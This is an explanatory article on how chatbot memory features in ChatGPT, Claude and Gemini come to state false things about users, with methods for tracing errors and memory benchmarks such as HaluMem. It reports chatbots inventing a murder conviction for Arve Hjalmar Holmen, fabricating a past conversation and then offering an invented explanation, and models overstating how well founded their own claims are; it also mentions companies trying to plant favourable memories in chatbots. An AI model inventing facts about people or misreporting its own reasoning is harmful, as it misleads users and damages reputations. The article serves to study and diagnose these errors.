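# When chatbots assert false facts about the user they are talking to

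## How a chatbot comes to make claims about its user

Chatbots that run on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, sometimes make false claims about their users. These range from a hobby the user does not have to ChatGPT's statement that a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had murdered two of his sons. In an invented example of the ordinary kind, an accountant who works from nine to five asks a chatbot for a four-week exercise plan. The chatbot answers that, since she works nights as a nurse, she should train in the late afternoon, before her shift.

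The chatbot could have produced that sentence in three ways, and the wording does not show which. The detail may be an invention, which the model generated because it fitted a plausible answer, though nothing in her messages or the product's records mentions nursing. It may come from a false memory, if the product keeps notes about her between conversations and one of them reads "works night shifts as a nurse" because in March she asked how her brother, who is a nurse, could sleep better during the day. (The note would be just as false if she had been a nurse in March and had retrained since.) Or her profession may be an inferred attribute, which the system concluded from her questions about shift rosters and drug names, though she never mentioned anyone's job.

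These routes can combine. If the system stores its guess, the guess also becomes a false memory and may return in later conversations with no sign that it began as a guess. How to remove the error still depends on where it came from. Deleting a stored note won't fix an invented claim, because there is no note to delete, and deleting a note that came from a guess may help only until the system guesses again.

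### What the model has to go on

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each possible next piece is, and the software picks one of the likely ones. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and on the context, which is the text the model is given. The context contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any other text the product adds.

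A model's weights may contain a good deal of information about famous people, but they usually contain little or none about a private person, and nobody can look up or edit a fact in them as in a database. The model can still produce an answer when it lacks information about the user. If a user asks for an exercise plan that fits their working day without describing that day, the model may invent a schedule for them. Developers train models to ask for the missing details or say they don't know, which makes such inventions rarer but doesn't rule them out.

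A memory feature stores text about the user and adds some of it to the model's context in later conversations. If that text includes "works night shifts as a nurse" and the user asks for an exercise plan, a good model will plan around night shifts, even if the memory is false. A more capable model therefore does not protect against a false memory, and may well apply it more thoroughly.

### The life of a memory entry

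A memory entry is a stored statement about the user, and the step that turns conversation into entries is called extraction. In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, the model did this itself. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that the instructions at the start of each chat described a tool named "bio", and that anything the model wrote to it would appear in the context of future chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 percent of them without being asked.

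Zannettou also found that 84 percent of the entries were directly grounded in what the users had supplied. The study compared entries with the conversation, not with the user's life, so some of the 84 percent may be false and some of the remaining 16 percent may be true. For example, if someone plays a role or pastes in a friend's cover letter, the resulting entry can match the chat but be wrong about the person.

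The next stage is updating, in which the system changes, merges or deletes existing entries. Many false memories were once true but have gone out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of its newest memory system, gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and later gets take-out suggestions for Singapore again. The new system is supposed to revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. It does this without a new message from the user and assumes that the trip took place. If the user canceled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the update would replace an outdated statement with a false one about the past.

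For other changes, the model has no date to check. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on how Gemini uses personal data, warns that the model may miss a divorce or a death in the family, and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Gemini may even fail to apply an explicit correction, recommending a steakhouse a week after a user says they don't usually eat steak.

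Retrieval is the step in which the system picks the entries to show the model before it answers. The system has to pick because the model's context is limited. Venkatachary says Gemini 3's limit is one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and notes that a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google calls selecting and condensing the relevant pieces "context packing". A bad selection can lead the model to make a false claim even when the records are true. For example, if a receipt shows that the user bought the first book in a series and a later email shows that they returned it the next day, a model that gets only the receipt will recommend the sequel.

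In the last step, writing the answer, the model can still misread the information it has. In two more of Venkatachary's examples, it may mistake a mother for a grandmother in an ambiguous email or treat an upcoming deadline as past. It may also use a true entry where the user doesn't want it. In *llm-memory*, a collection of his posts on the subject, Willison (2026) describes giving ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asking it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background, naming the California town where he is based. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before.

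If a chatbot tells an accountant that she is a nurse and she doesn't correct it, a system that later extracts facts from the chat might store the claim as a fact about her. The risk depends on the system's design. Willison cites notes by Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers such systems and found in 2025 that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations included the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. Leaving out the replies removes much of the risk, though OpenAI has since rebuilt the system.

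### From saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small portion of users in February 2024, and the full launch followed in April. The feature kept a list of "saved memories", which were short notes that the user could read and delete. By September 2024, ChatGPT was also telling users when it changed the list. OpenAI now describes this version as limited because the model wrote notes only during a conversation, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something, and let the notes become outdated.

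In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, including those that had produced no saved memory. In its announcement, OpenAI used the word "insights" for what ChatGPT gathers from past chats. The company now calls the method the first version of "dreaming", its name for a background process that synthesizes what to remember from many conversations. Free users got a lighter version that June, with only short-term continuity.

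In May 2025, Willison drew on an investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of his earlier conversations and inserted it at the start of every new one. When he asked for the text verbatim, the model printed what appeared to be his profile. It covered his town, his fondness for pelicans, his cooking, his habit of cross-checking figures, and the average length of his messages. He found it mostly accurate but disliked it. He had been able to browse the old notes and delete the unhelpful ones, but he could not do that with the profile.

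The third version dates from June 4, 2026, when *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported an overhaul of the dreaming system. Dreaming had until then supplemented the saved memories, and OpenAI says it was never sufficient on its own, but it is now the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. The system continually revises a broad picture of the user, who can read a summary of that picture and correct it. According to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as chats, and some users can still switch back to the old list of saved memories.

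OpenAI built this memory system partly to keep memories from going stale. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives factual recall in OpenAI's own tests as 82.8 percent, up from 67.9 percent a year earlier. But the system also makes the cause of an error harder to find. A false memory, which in 2024 was a line in a list, may in 2026 be a phrase that the system synthesized from several chats and an email and has since reworded. To trace it, an investigator needs its provenance, the record of who said the thing, when, and in which message. ChatGPT shows some of this in a "Sources" panel under its answers, but OpenAI cautions that the panel may not show every factor that shaped a response.

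### How Claude and Gemini differ

Claude's present design is closer to a list. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, either unprompted or at the user's request, and that everything it remembers appears under those topics in the settings. Claude searches old chats through a separate function, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call (a request from the model to another piece of software), with citations linking to the original chats. By default Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. If that exclusion works, a false accusation of a crime is unlikely to come from Claude's memory feature, though the model could still invent one.

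Descriptions of Claude's memory quickly go out of date. In September 2025, Willison described it as a pair of search tools with no stored profile. Anthropic then added a summary that the system refreshed every 24 hours. Some business customers still have that summary, but Anthropic has since moved everyone else to memory organized by topic.

Gemini can use the widest range of information from outside the current chat. Users can give it facts to remember, such as that they don't own a car, which Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* calls "saved info". Gemini also draws on past chats by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. If users switch on Personal Intelligence, Gemini can also use their Gmail, calendar, documents, photos, searches and YouTube history.

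Much of that material was never a statement to a chatbot, and some of it concerns other people. Venkatachary gives the example of a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets. Gemini may take the user for a fan and suggest more concerts, even though the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a similar case, in which Gemini wrongly assumes that a user loves golf because there are hundreds of photos of them at a golf course. Nobody told Gemini anything untrue in either case.

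Ellis (2026) writes in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that it can be difficult to keep track of what Gemini remembers. To address this, Google created a single page called Memory summary, where users can view, edit and delete these memories. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the rollout began in the United States in November 2026.

### When the listener is the subject

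Users are often the best available check on a chatbot's claims about them, and they are already in the conversation when an error occurs. An accountant knows at once that a chatbot is wrong to call her a nurse, but she may never find out that it gave her the wrong date for a battle.

Users can only check what appears on the screen. If the chatbot had scheduled every session for the late afternoon without giving a reason, the accountant would have seen an inconvenient plan but no false claim. Willison learned that ChatGPT was using his location because it happened to paint a sign. On another occasion, he asked a model to guess where a photo had been taken, then realized it could tell which town he was in from his earlier chats and had to rerun the experiment. OpenAI's help page says ChatGPT may also use remembered details, such as a location or a diet, in its web searches. If a detail is wrong,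 the user gets worse results with no explanation.

Users who inspect what a chatbot has stored about them may not see all of it or know when an answer relied on it. ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that it does not display individually. Gemini usually labels answers that relied on saved info, but Google says the label is occasionally wrong. Companies also have a commercial reason to show less. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, the former head of Microsoft's Bing, as saying that Microsoft planned to let users see and edit their profiles in its first memory feature, but hid them after people objected to lines like "Has narcissistic tendencies".

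People cannot check every claim about themselves against what they know. Zannettou found psychological insights about the user in 52 percent of the ChatGPT entries. A user can reject such a description but cannot disprove it with a recorded fact, as they could a claim about their employer or date of birth.

Claims about earlier conversations are hard to judge because the user may not remember what was said. If a chatbot tells a user that in March they said they would rather rent than buy, the user may simply accept it. There is some evidence that people are suggestible in this way. *ChatGPT peut modifier vos souvenirs* (Adrien, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which people watched an animated scene of an accident. A summary with a single false detail could change what they remembered of the scene. The experiment did not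 concern people's own chats, but people probably remember an exchange from months ago less well than a scene they have just watched, so the effect could plausibly be larger for chats.

The harm often comes more from the chatbot's advice than from the false statement itself. A steakhouse recommendation does little harm. Venkatachary's example of the mistaken deadline is more serious, because a user who wrongly believes the date has passed because of the model may not apply to a graduate program.

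## Tracing a false claim to its source

A false claim is easiest to trace before anyone tries to correct it. If the accountant in the earlier example tells the chatbot that she is not a nurse, she adds another message about nursing to her history, and the system may rewrite or delete the memory entry that would have explained the error. She should first copy the exact answer and note the date, the model, and whether the chatbot searched the web. Then she can ask the question again with personalization off, look for a memory entry or a cited source, and find her own message behind it. She can also check whether the chatbot made the claim before she did, and compare the dates.

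Engineers who can read the whole memory store can trace a false claim more directly. *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on contaminated long-term memory, checks the store first, then the retrieved text, and attributes the claim to the model's own generation only if neither explains it. Users can see only part of the store, so they have to start by testing how the chatbot behaves.

### The same question with personalization off

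Users can start a temporary ChatGPT chat as "Unpersonalized", which, according to OpenAI, leaves out existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. They have to choose this before the conversation begins. Temporary chats do not create or update memories, so users can ask several times without affecting memory, as long as they don't save the chat afterward.

The retest should repeat the original question word for word, with the same model and web search setting but with memory turned off. Asking "What do you know about me?" doesn't reproduce the situation in which the error arose. If the new exercise plan also assumes night shifts, the claim can arise without the memory feature, and it probably came from the wording of the question, a web page or the model's weights. If the new plan doesn't assume night shifts, memory becomes the most likely source.

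One answer without the false claim is weak evidence, though, because the software picks among several likely continuations. If the model invents night shifts in 30 percent of its answers to this question with no memory involved, the chance that five answers in a row are free of them is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. For ten answers, it is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Asking ten times in each mode, with a new chat each time, is better. The personalized attempts can use temporary chats too.

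Comparing the answers with each other can also help identify the source. If the unpersonalized chatbot calls the accountant a nurse in one plan and a baker in the next, it is probably making up the jobs. The same wrong job in chat after chat suggests either a stored record or a clue in the question, such as a mention of shift rosters, that keeps leading the model to the same guess.

Some details come from the user's account or device. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print a profile of him that included the name on his account, his type of phone and his local hour. It also placed him in the United States, with a warning that this might be wrong if he was using a VPN, which can hide a user's location. Someone who gets a false claim about their name or location should check their account and device before searching old chats.

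### Entries, cited sources and the chatbot's explanation

The next step is to look for the claim in the memory summary, saved memories, custom instructions, and any files or connected apps. A matching entry makes memory the likely cause, unless the entry is newer than the answer. In that case, the system may have saved the chatbot's own mistake as a memory.

Even an older entry may have had little effect. For *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers put a passing remark into an unrelated chat, such as one about organizing a garage, and let five models write their own memory notes. The notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78 to 100 percent of cases, against at most 5 percent when the chat lacked the remark. The researchers then asked a question on which a model could leave out important information. Gemini's omission rate was 14 percentage points higher than with no earlier chat,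 but most of that increase occurred even without the remark, when the rate rose by 11 points. The remark itself had a clear effect only on DeepSeek, where it added 8 points.

The user can run a rougher version of this comparison by saving a copy of the entry, deleting or correcting the original, and asking the same question again, ideally ten times. If the claim disappears, the entry was probably the source. If it doesn't, she can't rule the entry out yet, because OpenAI says deletions can take time to spread through the system. The information may also survive in another chat or file. *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) cites a July 2025 finding by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology that systems sometimes bring back memories that users have deleted.

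The false claim may still have come from ChatGPT's memory feature even if the user finds no entry for it, because the memory summary and the "Sources" panel are both incomplete. If the panel lists an old chat or an email, the user should open it and check whether it contains the claim.

A cited web page may not contain the claim, and a page that does may itself be wrong. In 2026, the technology site Futurism reported that the reporter Thomas Germain had published a made-up post about his own talent for eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it as fact, though Claude was not. In such a case, the citation correctly identifies the source, and the page needs correcting.

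Many users will ask the chatbot why it made the claim. The answer can offer a lead, but the model generates it the same way it generated the claim and may have no access to the real cause. ChatGPT gave Willison two reasons for the Half Moon Bay sign. His profile supports only one, that he had mentioned the town before. Nothing confirms the other, that the model chose the sign to suit the setting, and ChatGPT could have made up this plausible explanation when he asked.

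Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested this kind of self-knowledge on a large scale. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and had the models write texts such as dating profiles. Each model then classified the claims in its own texts, and a separate model judged the same texts. The small model Qwen3-8B classified 13 percent of its claims as going beyond the evidence, while the judge classified 49 percent that way. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 20 and 45 percent.

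Across the 12 models, those that admitted least to making unsupported claims about the user tended to make the most (a rank correlation of −0.60). With so few models, this could be chance, as the uncertainty interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Self-audit worked better within a single model. Sun and colleagues found that models ranked an unsupported claim as more doubtful than a supported one between 58 and 83 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A user can therefore reasonably ask a chatbot which of its statements about them is the most doubtful, but not rely on its assurance that a statement is well founded.

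### The message behind the entry

If there is an entry, the next step is to find the user message that led to it. Zannettou and colleagues did this for all 2,050 entries in their ChatGPT study, using data exports that the participants had requested from OpenAI. The exports record each time ChatGPT's memory tool stored something and link it to the preceding user message. A user can request the same kind of export. This method works for notes that the model writes during a conversation, but an entry that a background process synthesizes from many chats may have no single source message.

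The search has to go well beyond the last message. In the study, the overlap between memory entries and the users' own text was 47 percent when the researchers compared each entry with only the message that triggered it. Adding the user's earlier messages from the same conversation raised the overlap to 63 percent, and using the full history, which included earlier memory entries, raised it to 84 percent. Old entries may therefore have shaped new ones, and one false memory can be the source of another.

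The user then compares what she wrote with what the system stored. If the two agree, she did say it, perhaps as a joke, in a role-play, or when it was still true. If the message was about someone else, the system has attached the statement to the wrong person. The entry may also be stronger or weaker than the message. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which may be true but isn't what the person said. *MemFail* (2026), which describes tests for memory systems, gives an example of a weaker entry, in which "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts".

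If no message matches an entry, the entry may still have a source. An AI judge rated 4 percent of the entries in the ChatGPT study as unsupported and another 5 percent as weakly supported. The researchers read a sample and found that some low-rated entries may have drawn on uploaded files, which the judge couldn't see. So users should check their attachments before concluding that the system made an entry up.

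An entry's wording doesn't show how reliable its source was. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which models acted on stored statements according to how confidently the statements were phrased, whether or not they named a source. Storing and condensing memories could turn hearsay and outdated remarks into unqualified statements of fact. "I might go back to nursing" could become "User is a nurse", and a later model would treat the shorter version as certain.

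### Who said it first

The chatbot's side of the conversation needs checking too. Suppose the accountant finds that she once wrote "Yes, that schedule works" after the chatbot proposed a schedule "for your night shifts". The chatbot introduced the claim that she works nights, and she accepted the schedule without noticing it. Her reply could be mistaken for confirmation of the claim if it were read without the chatbot's message.

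If the chatbot did make the claim first, there may still be an earlier source. It may have been repeating an entry from another chat, which came from a misread message months before, so the trace has to go back to the first error.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, define this idea exactly. They record every operation in a memory system, with its inputs and outputs. An operation is a candidate for the original error if it was faulty even though every operation that fed into it was correct. It is decisive if the final answer would have been right had that operation and everything after it worked properly. The original error is the earliest operation that meets both conditions.

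In the accountant's case, the original error was in the extraction step in March, which turned a question about her brother into an entry about her. Retrieval later picked that entry because it was relevant to an exercise plan, and the model used it appropriately, so neither step introduced the error. If the system had stored her job correctly and a later update had overwritten it, the update would be the original error.

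Automatic tracing is still difficult even with a complete record. Deng and colleagues collected 160 failures from four systems and had five people identify the faulty operation in each. With GPT-5.4 as the investigator, their method identified the right type of error in 54 percent of cases and the exact operation in 38 percent. A version that searched the record by keyword found the operation in 46 percent. When the model had the record but used neither method, it scored 52 percent on type and 19 percent on operation, so the methods helped mainly with finding the operation and hardly at all with identifying the type of error. These were failures to answer questions correctly, and not all of them were false claims about a user, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But a company that says it has found the cause of a false memory should be able to identify the operation, not just the type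 of error.

### Dates

The last check compares four dates: when the user wrote the message, when the system created or changed the entry, when the facts changed, and when the chatbot made the claim. If the message was true when the user wrote it and the facts changed afterward, the entry is out of date. If the chatbot made the claim before the entry existed, the entry can't have caused it.

The profile that Willison extracted in May 2025 shows how useful dates can be. It recorded that he was based in Half Moon Bay and had mentioned this between June and October 2024. If he had moved that winter, those dates would have shown that the evidence predated the move. But when a system rewrites its memories in the background, an entry with yesterday's date may contain a fact from two years ago, so the date of the original message is a more reliable guide to the fact's age than the date of the entry.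 Some ChatGPT users can view a version history for the older saved memories.

### How researchers classify the errors

Researchers usually sort memory errors by the step that failed. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of errors in AI agents, distinguishes retrieving irrelevant or nonexistent memories from wrongly changing or deleting them. It traces both to four causes: bad or missing content in the initial memory, poor retrieval, wrong priorities when the system forgets or merges entries, and inaccurate writing to memory. *MemFail* separates failures of summarizing, storage, retrieval and reasoning, and attributes reasoning failures to the model rather than the memory. The HaluMem benchmark also scores the steps separately.

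Identifying the step that failed helps engineers, who need to know which component to repair. A user who wants to remove a false claim also needs to know where its content came from. The same faulty extraction step can store the chatbot's own suggestion, the job of the user's brother or a line from a short story as a fact about the user. The causes below are therefore sorted by the origin of the content.

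Invented claims are the best documented, because some of the people they concerned filed formal complaints, one of which quotes the chatbot's answer in full. Most of the public evidence on memory features in 2025 and 2026 consists of laboratory tests, anonymized entries and users' own accounts. Willison's sign is one of the better-described incidents, but the fact behind it was true.

### Invention about a little-known person

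In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual who has never been accused of a crime, typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT. The complaint that the privacy organization noyb (2025) filed for him reproduces the reply, which described him as a Norwegian who had gained attention because of a tragic event. According to the reply, his two sons, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and he was convicted of murdering them and of attempting to murder his third son. The reply gave his sentence as 21 years in prison, described as the maximum penalty in Norway. It added that the case had shocked the local community and the nation, received wide media coverage, and drawn attention to mental health and complicated family relationships.

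The murders, trial and sentence were made up, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age difference in the story was close to the real one. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) stresses this mixture of true and false details, which makes the story easier to believe for anyone who knows the family.

The source of the true details is unclear. Holmen told the BBC (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*) that the age gap suggested ChatGPT had some accurate information about him. It may have, but it could also have guessed. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and so a fairly likely guess for someone with a Norwegian name, and a gap of about three years between brothers is common. Holmen had also made other searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and noyb acknowledged to the BBC that these could have influenced the answer.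 If they were in the same conversation, their text was part of the model's context. The other searches had also produced several different stories, all wrong, which suggests that the model was making up a new story each time rather than repeating one it had learned.

By the time noyb filed the complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had stopped telling Holmen this story. OpenAI had released a new model and added web search for questions about who someone is. With search, the model's context contains pages that mention the person, so it can summarize them and is less likely to make up missing facts. Search is probably the main reason ChatGPT stopped, but because the model changed too, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two effects.

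Search doesn't change the model's weights, and noyb objects that the incorrect data may remain in the system. That description may not be quite right. If the model made up the murders while generating its answer, there was never a stored sentence to delete, but the model could still tend to produce such stories when it has to answer without search.

ChatGPT made a similar but much smaller error about the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, getting his date of birth wrong. He asked OpenAI to stop this, but the company said it couldn't correct the date and could only block the information on certain prompts. OpenAI also didn't disclose which data had led to the date, so he couldn't trace it. noyb's complaint of April 2024 described him only as a public figure, but he confirmed to Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, that he was the person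 concerned. A chatbot can get a fact about a well-known person wrong if that fact is rare or missing in its training data.

Lukasz Olejnik, a Polish cybersecurity researcher, reported in 2023 that a biography ChatGPT wrote about him contained false statements. Meyer notes that he complained to Poland's privacy regulator. His case probably belongs in this group, although a wrong biography can also come from mixing up two people.

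Smaller inventions of the same kind are easy to produce. For Futurism's *Down the AI-sle*, a reporter asked several chatbots who various people were married to. Gemini connected the writer Rax King with a man named Lavery, who said they were friendly but he didn't know her especially well.

### Does the model lack the fact or fail to use it?

Once memory, messages and web pages are ruled out, the remaining possible source is the model itself. It may lack the information, or it may have the right information and still give the wrong answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test for telling these cases apart. The investigator asks the same question in different words, without adding hints. If at least one version gets the right answer, the model has the information and the error is a "semantic illusion". If every version gets a confident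 wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation", which suggests that the model lacks the information or can't retrieve it. If no version gets the right answer but the model sometimes says it is unsure, the result counts as expressed uncertainty, not a hallucination.

About ten rephrasings are enough for fairly stable results. The distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations matters because the remedies differ. Kim and colleagues found that, across seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty, about 30 percent of the semantic illusions detected were corrected, but only 4 percent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of the confabulations. If the answer Holmen received was a confabulation, that would fit with web search having changed it.

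Allowing the model to say "I don't know" had a large effect. Without that option, 36 percent of the wrong answers were confabulations and 2 percent expressed uncertainty. With it, confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32 percent. A user can try this by adding "If you are not sure, say so" to the question. If the model then says it doesn't know instead of repeating the false claim, it probably had no basis for the claim.

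This test has limits when applied to claims about users. The experiments used trivia questions and two fairly small models. An eleventh rephrasing might bring out a right answer that the first ten missed, so the test can't prove that knowledge is absent. A model can also be right by luck. One correct answer in ten about how many children someone has means little, but one correct full date of birth is strong evidence of knowledge, because there are thousands of possible dates. The rephrased questions also mustn't give the answer away. If Schrems had asked "Wasn't I born in October?", he would have been testing whether the model would repeat his suggestion.

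### The chatbot's suggestion stored as the user's fact

This error is easy to recognize if the old chat survives. The entry resembles something the chatbot wrote, and the user either said nothing similar or replied only with a brief "thanks".

Zannettou and colleagues published one entry that is probably an example. A user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting than travel writer and photographer. The resulting entry listed the new occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, which ChatGPT seems to have chosen itself. The person was apparently a character in a story, so the entry may be accurate as a note about the story. It becomes a false memory if the system later mistakes the character for the user.

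Guesses can accumulate in the same way. In an eight-round conversation trial by Sun and colleagues, most models added roughly 5 to 15 inferred attributes per round, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5 percent of the earlier ones. Ordinary products may behave better, because the trial had only two invented users and Sun and colleagues instructed the models to preserve what they had stored.

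Sometimes the model invented the memory entry. According to *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), models rarely do this in normal use but do it more often when they have to make hundreds of updates in a row. An unexplained entry can also come from a third party. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies trying to get chatbots to remember them as trusted sources or to recommend their products first.

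It is hard to tell from the public record how often memory systems store useless or invented entries in everyday use. The developer jamebobob ran a personal AI agent for 32 days, audited all 10,134 entries in its memory and judged 97.8 percent to be junk, a broader category than false entries (*mem0-vigil-recall*, 2026). This is one person's report on one modified system, which used a very small model to extract entries for the first 20 days.

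### Another person's details

In these cases, the entry is usually true of someone other than the user. The user mentioned a brother, a client or a fictional character, and the system recorded the detail as a fact about the user. People often ask chatbots for help on behalf of others, so even many questions about one topic don't show whom it concerns. An accountant who asks about night shifts every week may be asking for a brother who keeps calling her for advice.

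Uploaded documents carry the same risk. In another example from Zannettou and colleagues, a user attached a file and asked for a cover letter about "my experience". ChatGPT stored a name as the user's, probably taken from the file. If the file was a friend's résumé rather than the user's own, the stored name is wrong. The published examples are anonymous, so nobody can check whether the stored details are true.

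Hearsay is a related problem. If a user writes "my sister says I'm lactose intolerant", the statement is about the user but comes from someone who may be wrong. *Manufactured Confidence* describes hearsay as a blind spot for nearly all the models it covers. An entry that reads "User is lactose intolerant" doesn't show the next model that the claim came from the sister and may not have been confirmed by a doctor.

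Web search can cause the same confusion, without any memory entry, when it finds a page about someone else with the user's name. The details on the cited page are consistent with each other because they describe a real person.

### Expired entries and wrongly settled conflicts

An expired entry, as in OpenAI's Singapore example, exactly matches an old message. The source of the error depends on whether the user told the chatbot about the change. If she moved from Berlin to Hamburg and never mentioned it, the system had no new information to update from, and the remedy is to tell it. If she did mention Hamburg and the entry still lists Berlin, the system failed to update it.

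In the second situation, the user will find two messages that disagree, and the system has followed the wrong one. *MemFail* gives the example of Dan, who used to like pizza and now says he hates it, while the system keeps the old entry. A system can also treat compatible facts as conflicting, for instance by rejecting "Dan likes burgers" because it already has "Dan likes pizza".

The newer statement isn't always the right one to keep. A user may say "I'm vegetarian this month" or write a single message in character, and a system that always prefers the latest statement will overwrite a correct entry. Lin and colleagues point out that some conflicts are hard to detect because two memories look alike except for an important detail. The evidence for this cause comes from constructed tests. In a real case, the best proof is the two dated messages and the current entry.

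### An invented past conversation

A chatbot may also claim that the user said something in an earlier chat that never took place. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory/Context Corruption & Contradiction in ChatGPT (GPT-4.5)*, a user reports that ChatGPT claimed to remember an exact bullet point, "Each chat is isolated", from an earlier conversation it identified by title. When the user challenged this, ChatGPT replied that it had put together a plausible answer from the titles and topics the user had supplied.

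That explanation may well be correct, but the model generated it when pressed, so it deserves no more trust than the original claim. The user can check by searching the chat history for the quoted words and then for the topic. If neither appears, the model probably invented the exchange, unless the user deleted the chat, held it in temporary mode or used a different account. The evidence for this kind of error consists of user reports like this one, which show that it can happen but not how often.

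## Measuring how often stored memories are wrong

Reports from individual users can't show how often a memory feature is wrong about people, because nobody knows how many correct memories it stored for each mistake. To calculate a rate, researchers need conversations where they already know what the system should store. They usually invent the users, generate months or years of chats for them, and check the memory system against those chats.

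Most of these tests consist of factual questions about the chats, as *UTILMEM* (2026) notes in a comparison of them, and score only the final answer. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) names LongMemEval and LoCoMo as the two most widely used. LongMemEval has 500 questions. Some concern facts that changed during the chats, and some can't be answered from the chats, so the system should decline to answer them. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about conversations that run to hundreds of turns.

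### What a final answer can't show

Suppose a tester asks a system what the accountant does for a living, and it answers "nurse". Extraction may have stored her brother's job as hers, updating may have overwritten the right job, retrieval may have picked the wrong entry, or the model may have had the right entry and ignored it. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, describe the process with formulas that combine into one:

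answer = A(R(U(E(D)), q), q)

Here D is the dialogue, E is extraction, U is updating, R is retrieval, q is the question, and A is the model that writes the answer. The test compares only the answer with the reference, so a score of zero doesn't show which of the four steps failed. PersonaMem, which asks about 6,000 multiple-choice questions about simulated users, has the same limitation.

A chatbot may answer every question correctly and still have stored false memories that none of the questions cover. Task success is an even weaker sign that its memories are accurate. In *MemAudit* (2026), simulated users worked through everyday tasks with an assistant, and task completion was near its maximum for every system, regardless of what the system had remembered.

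*MemGuard* sorted LoCoMo errors by the earliest step that failed. When the system answered even though the conversation didn't contain enough information, 97.7 percent of the errors came from writing to memory. When the conversation contained the right answer, 63.8 percent came from retrieval. A developer who saw only the wrong answers could easily have fixed the wrong component.

LongMemEval lists the relevant sessions for each question, so a tester can check whether the system retrieved them. This check doesn't show whether the memory entries are true.

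### How HaluMem scores each step

Chen and colleagues first posted HaluMem in November 2025. They created 20 fictional users, gave each a profile, a career and changing preferences, and generated conversations from these details. The dataset includes 14,948 reference memory entries and 3,467 questions. When a fact changes, the new reference entry also records the entry it replaces. The researchers give the system under test the chats in order and score its memory after each session.

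Of the two versions, the medium one has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The long one has the same users, reference entries and questions, but Chen and colleagues padded its chats with irrelevant exchanges, such as math problems and encyclopedia questions, until each history reached about a million tokens.

HaluMem also contains 2,648 distractors, which are false but plausible claims about the user that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported them. The user says thank you and goes on to talk about Linda and Joseph. If a memory system then stores Mark as a supportive friend, it has recorded the assistant's false claim as a fact about the user.

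The main measures are simple fractions:

- Recall = reference entries the system stored correctly / reference entries it should have stored
- Accuracy = total score of the stored entries / number of stored entries, where an entry scores 1 if the sources fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do, and 0 if they don't
- False Memory Resistance = distractors the system did not store / all distractors
- For updates and for questions, the shares that the system got right, got wrong, or missed

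False Memory Resistance is the measure closest to this subject, but it is easy to misread because a system that stores nothing scores 100 percent.

### Remembering more and storing more falsehoods

Chen and colleagues tested six memory systems that developers can attach to a chatbot, including Mem0, Memobase and MemOS. GPT-4o wrote the answers from what each system retrieved.

| System and version of the test | Recall | False Memory Resistance | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Missing or incomplete answers |
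|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, medium | 42.91% | 56.80% | 53.02% | 19.17% | 27.81% |
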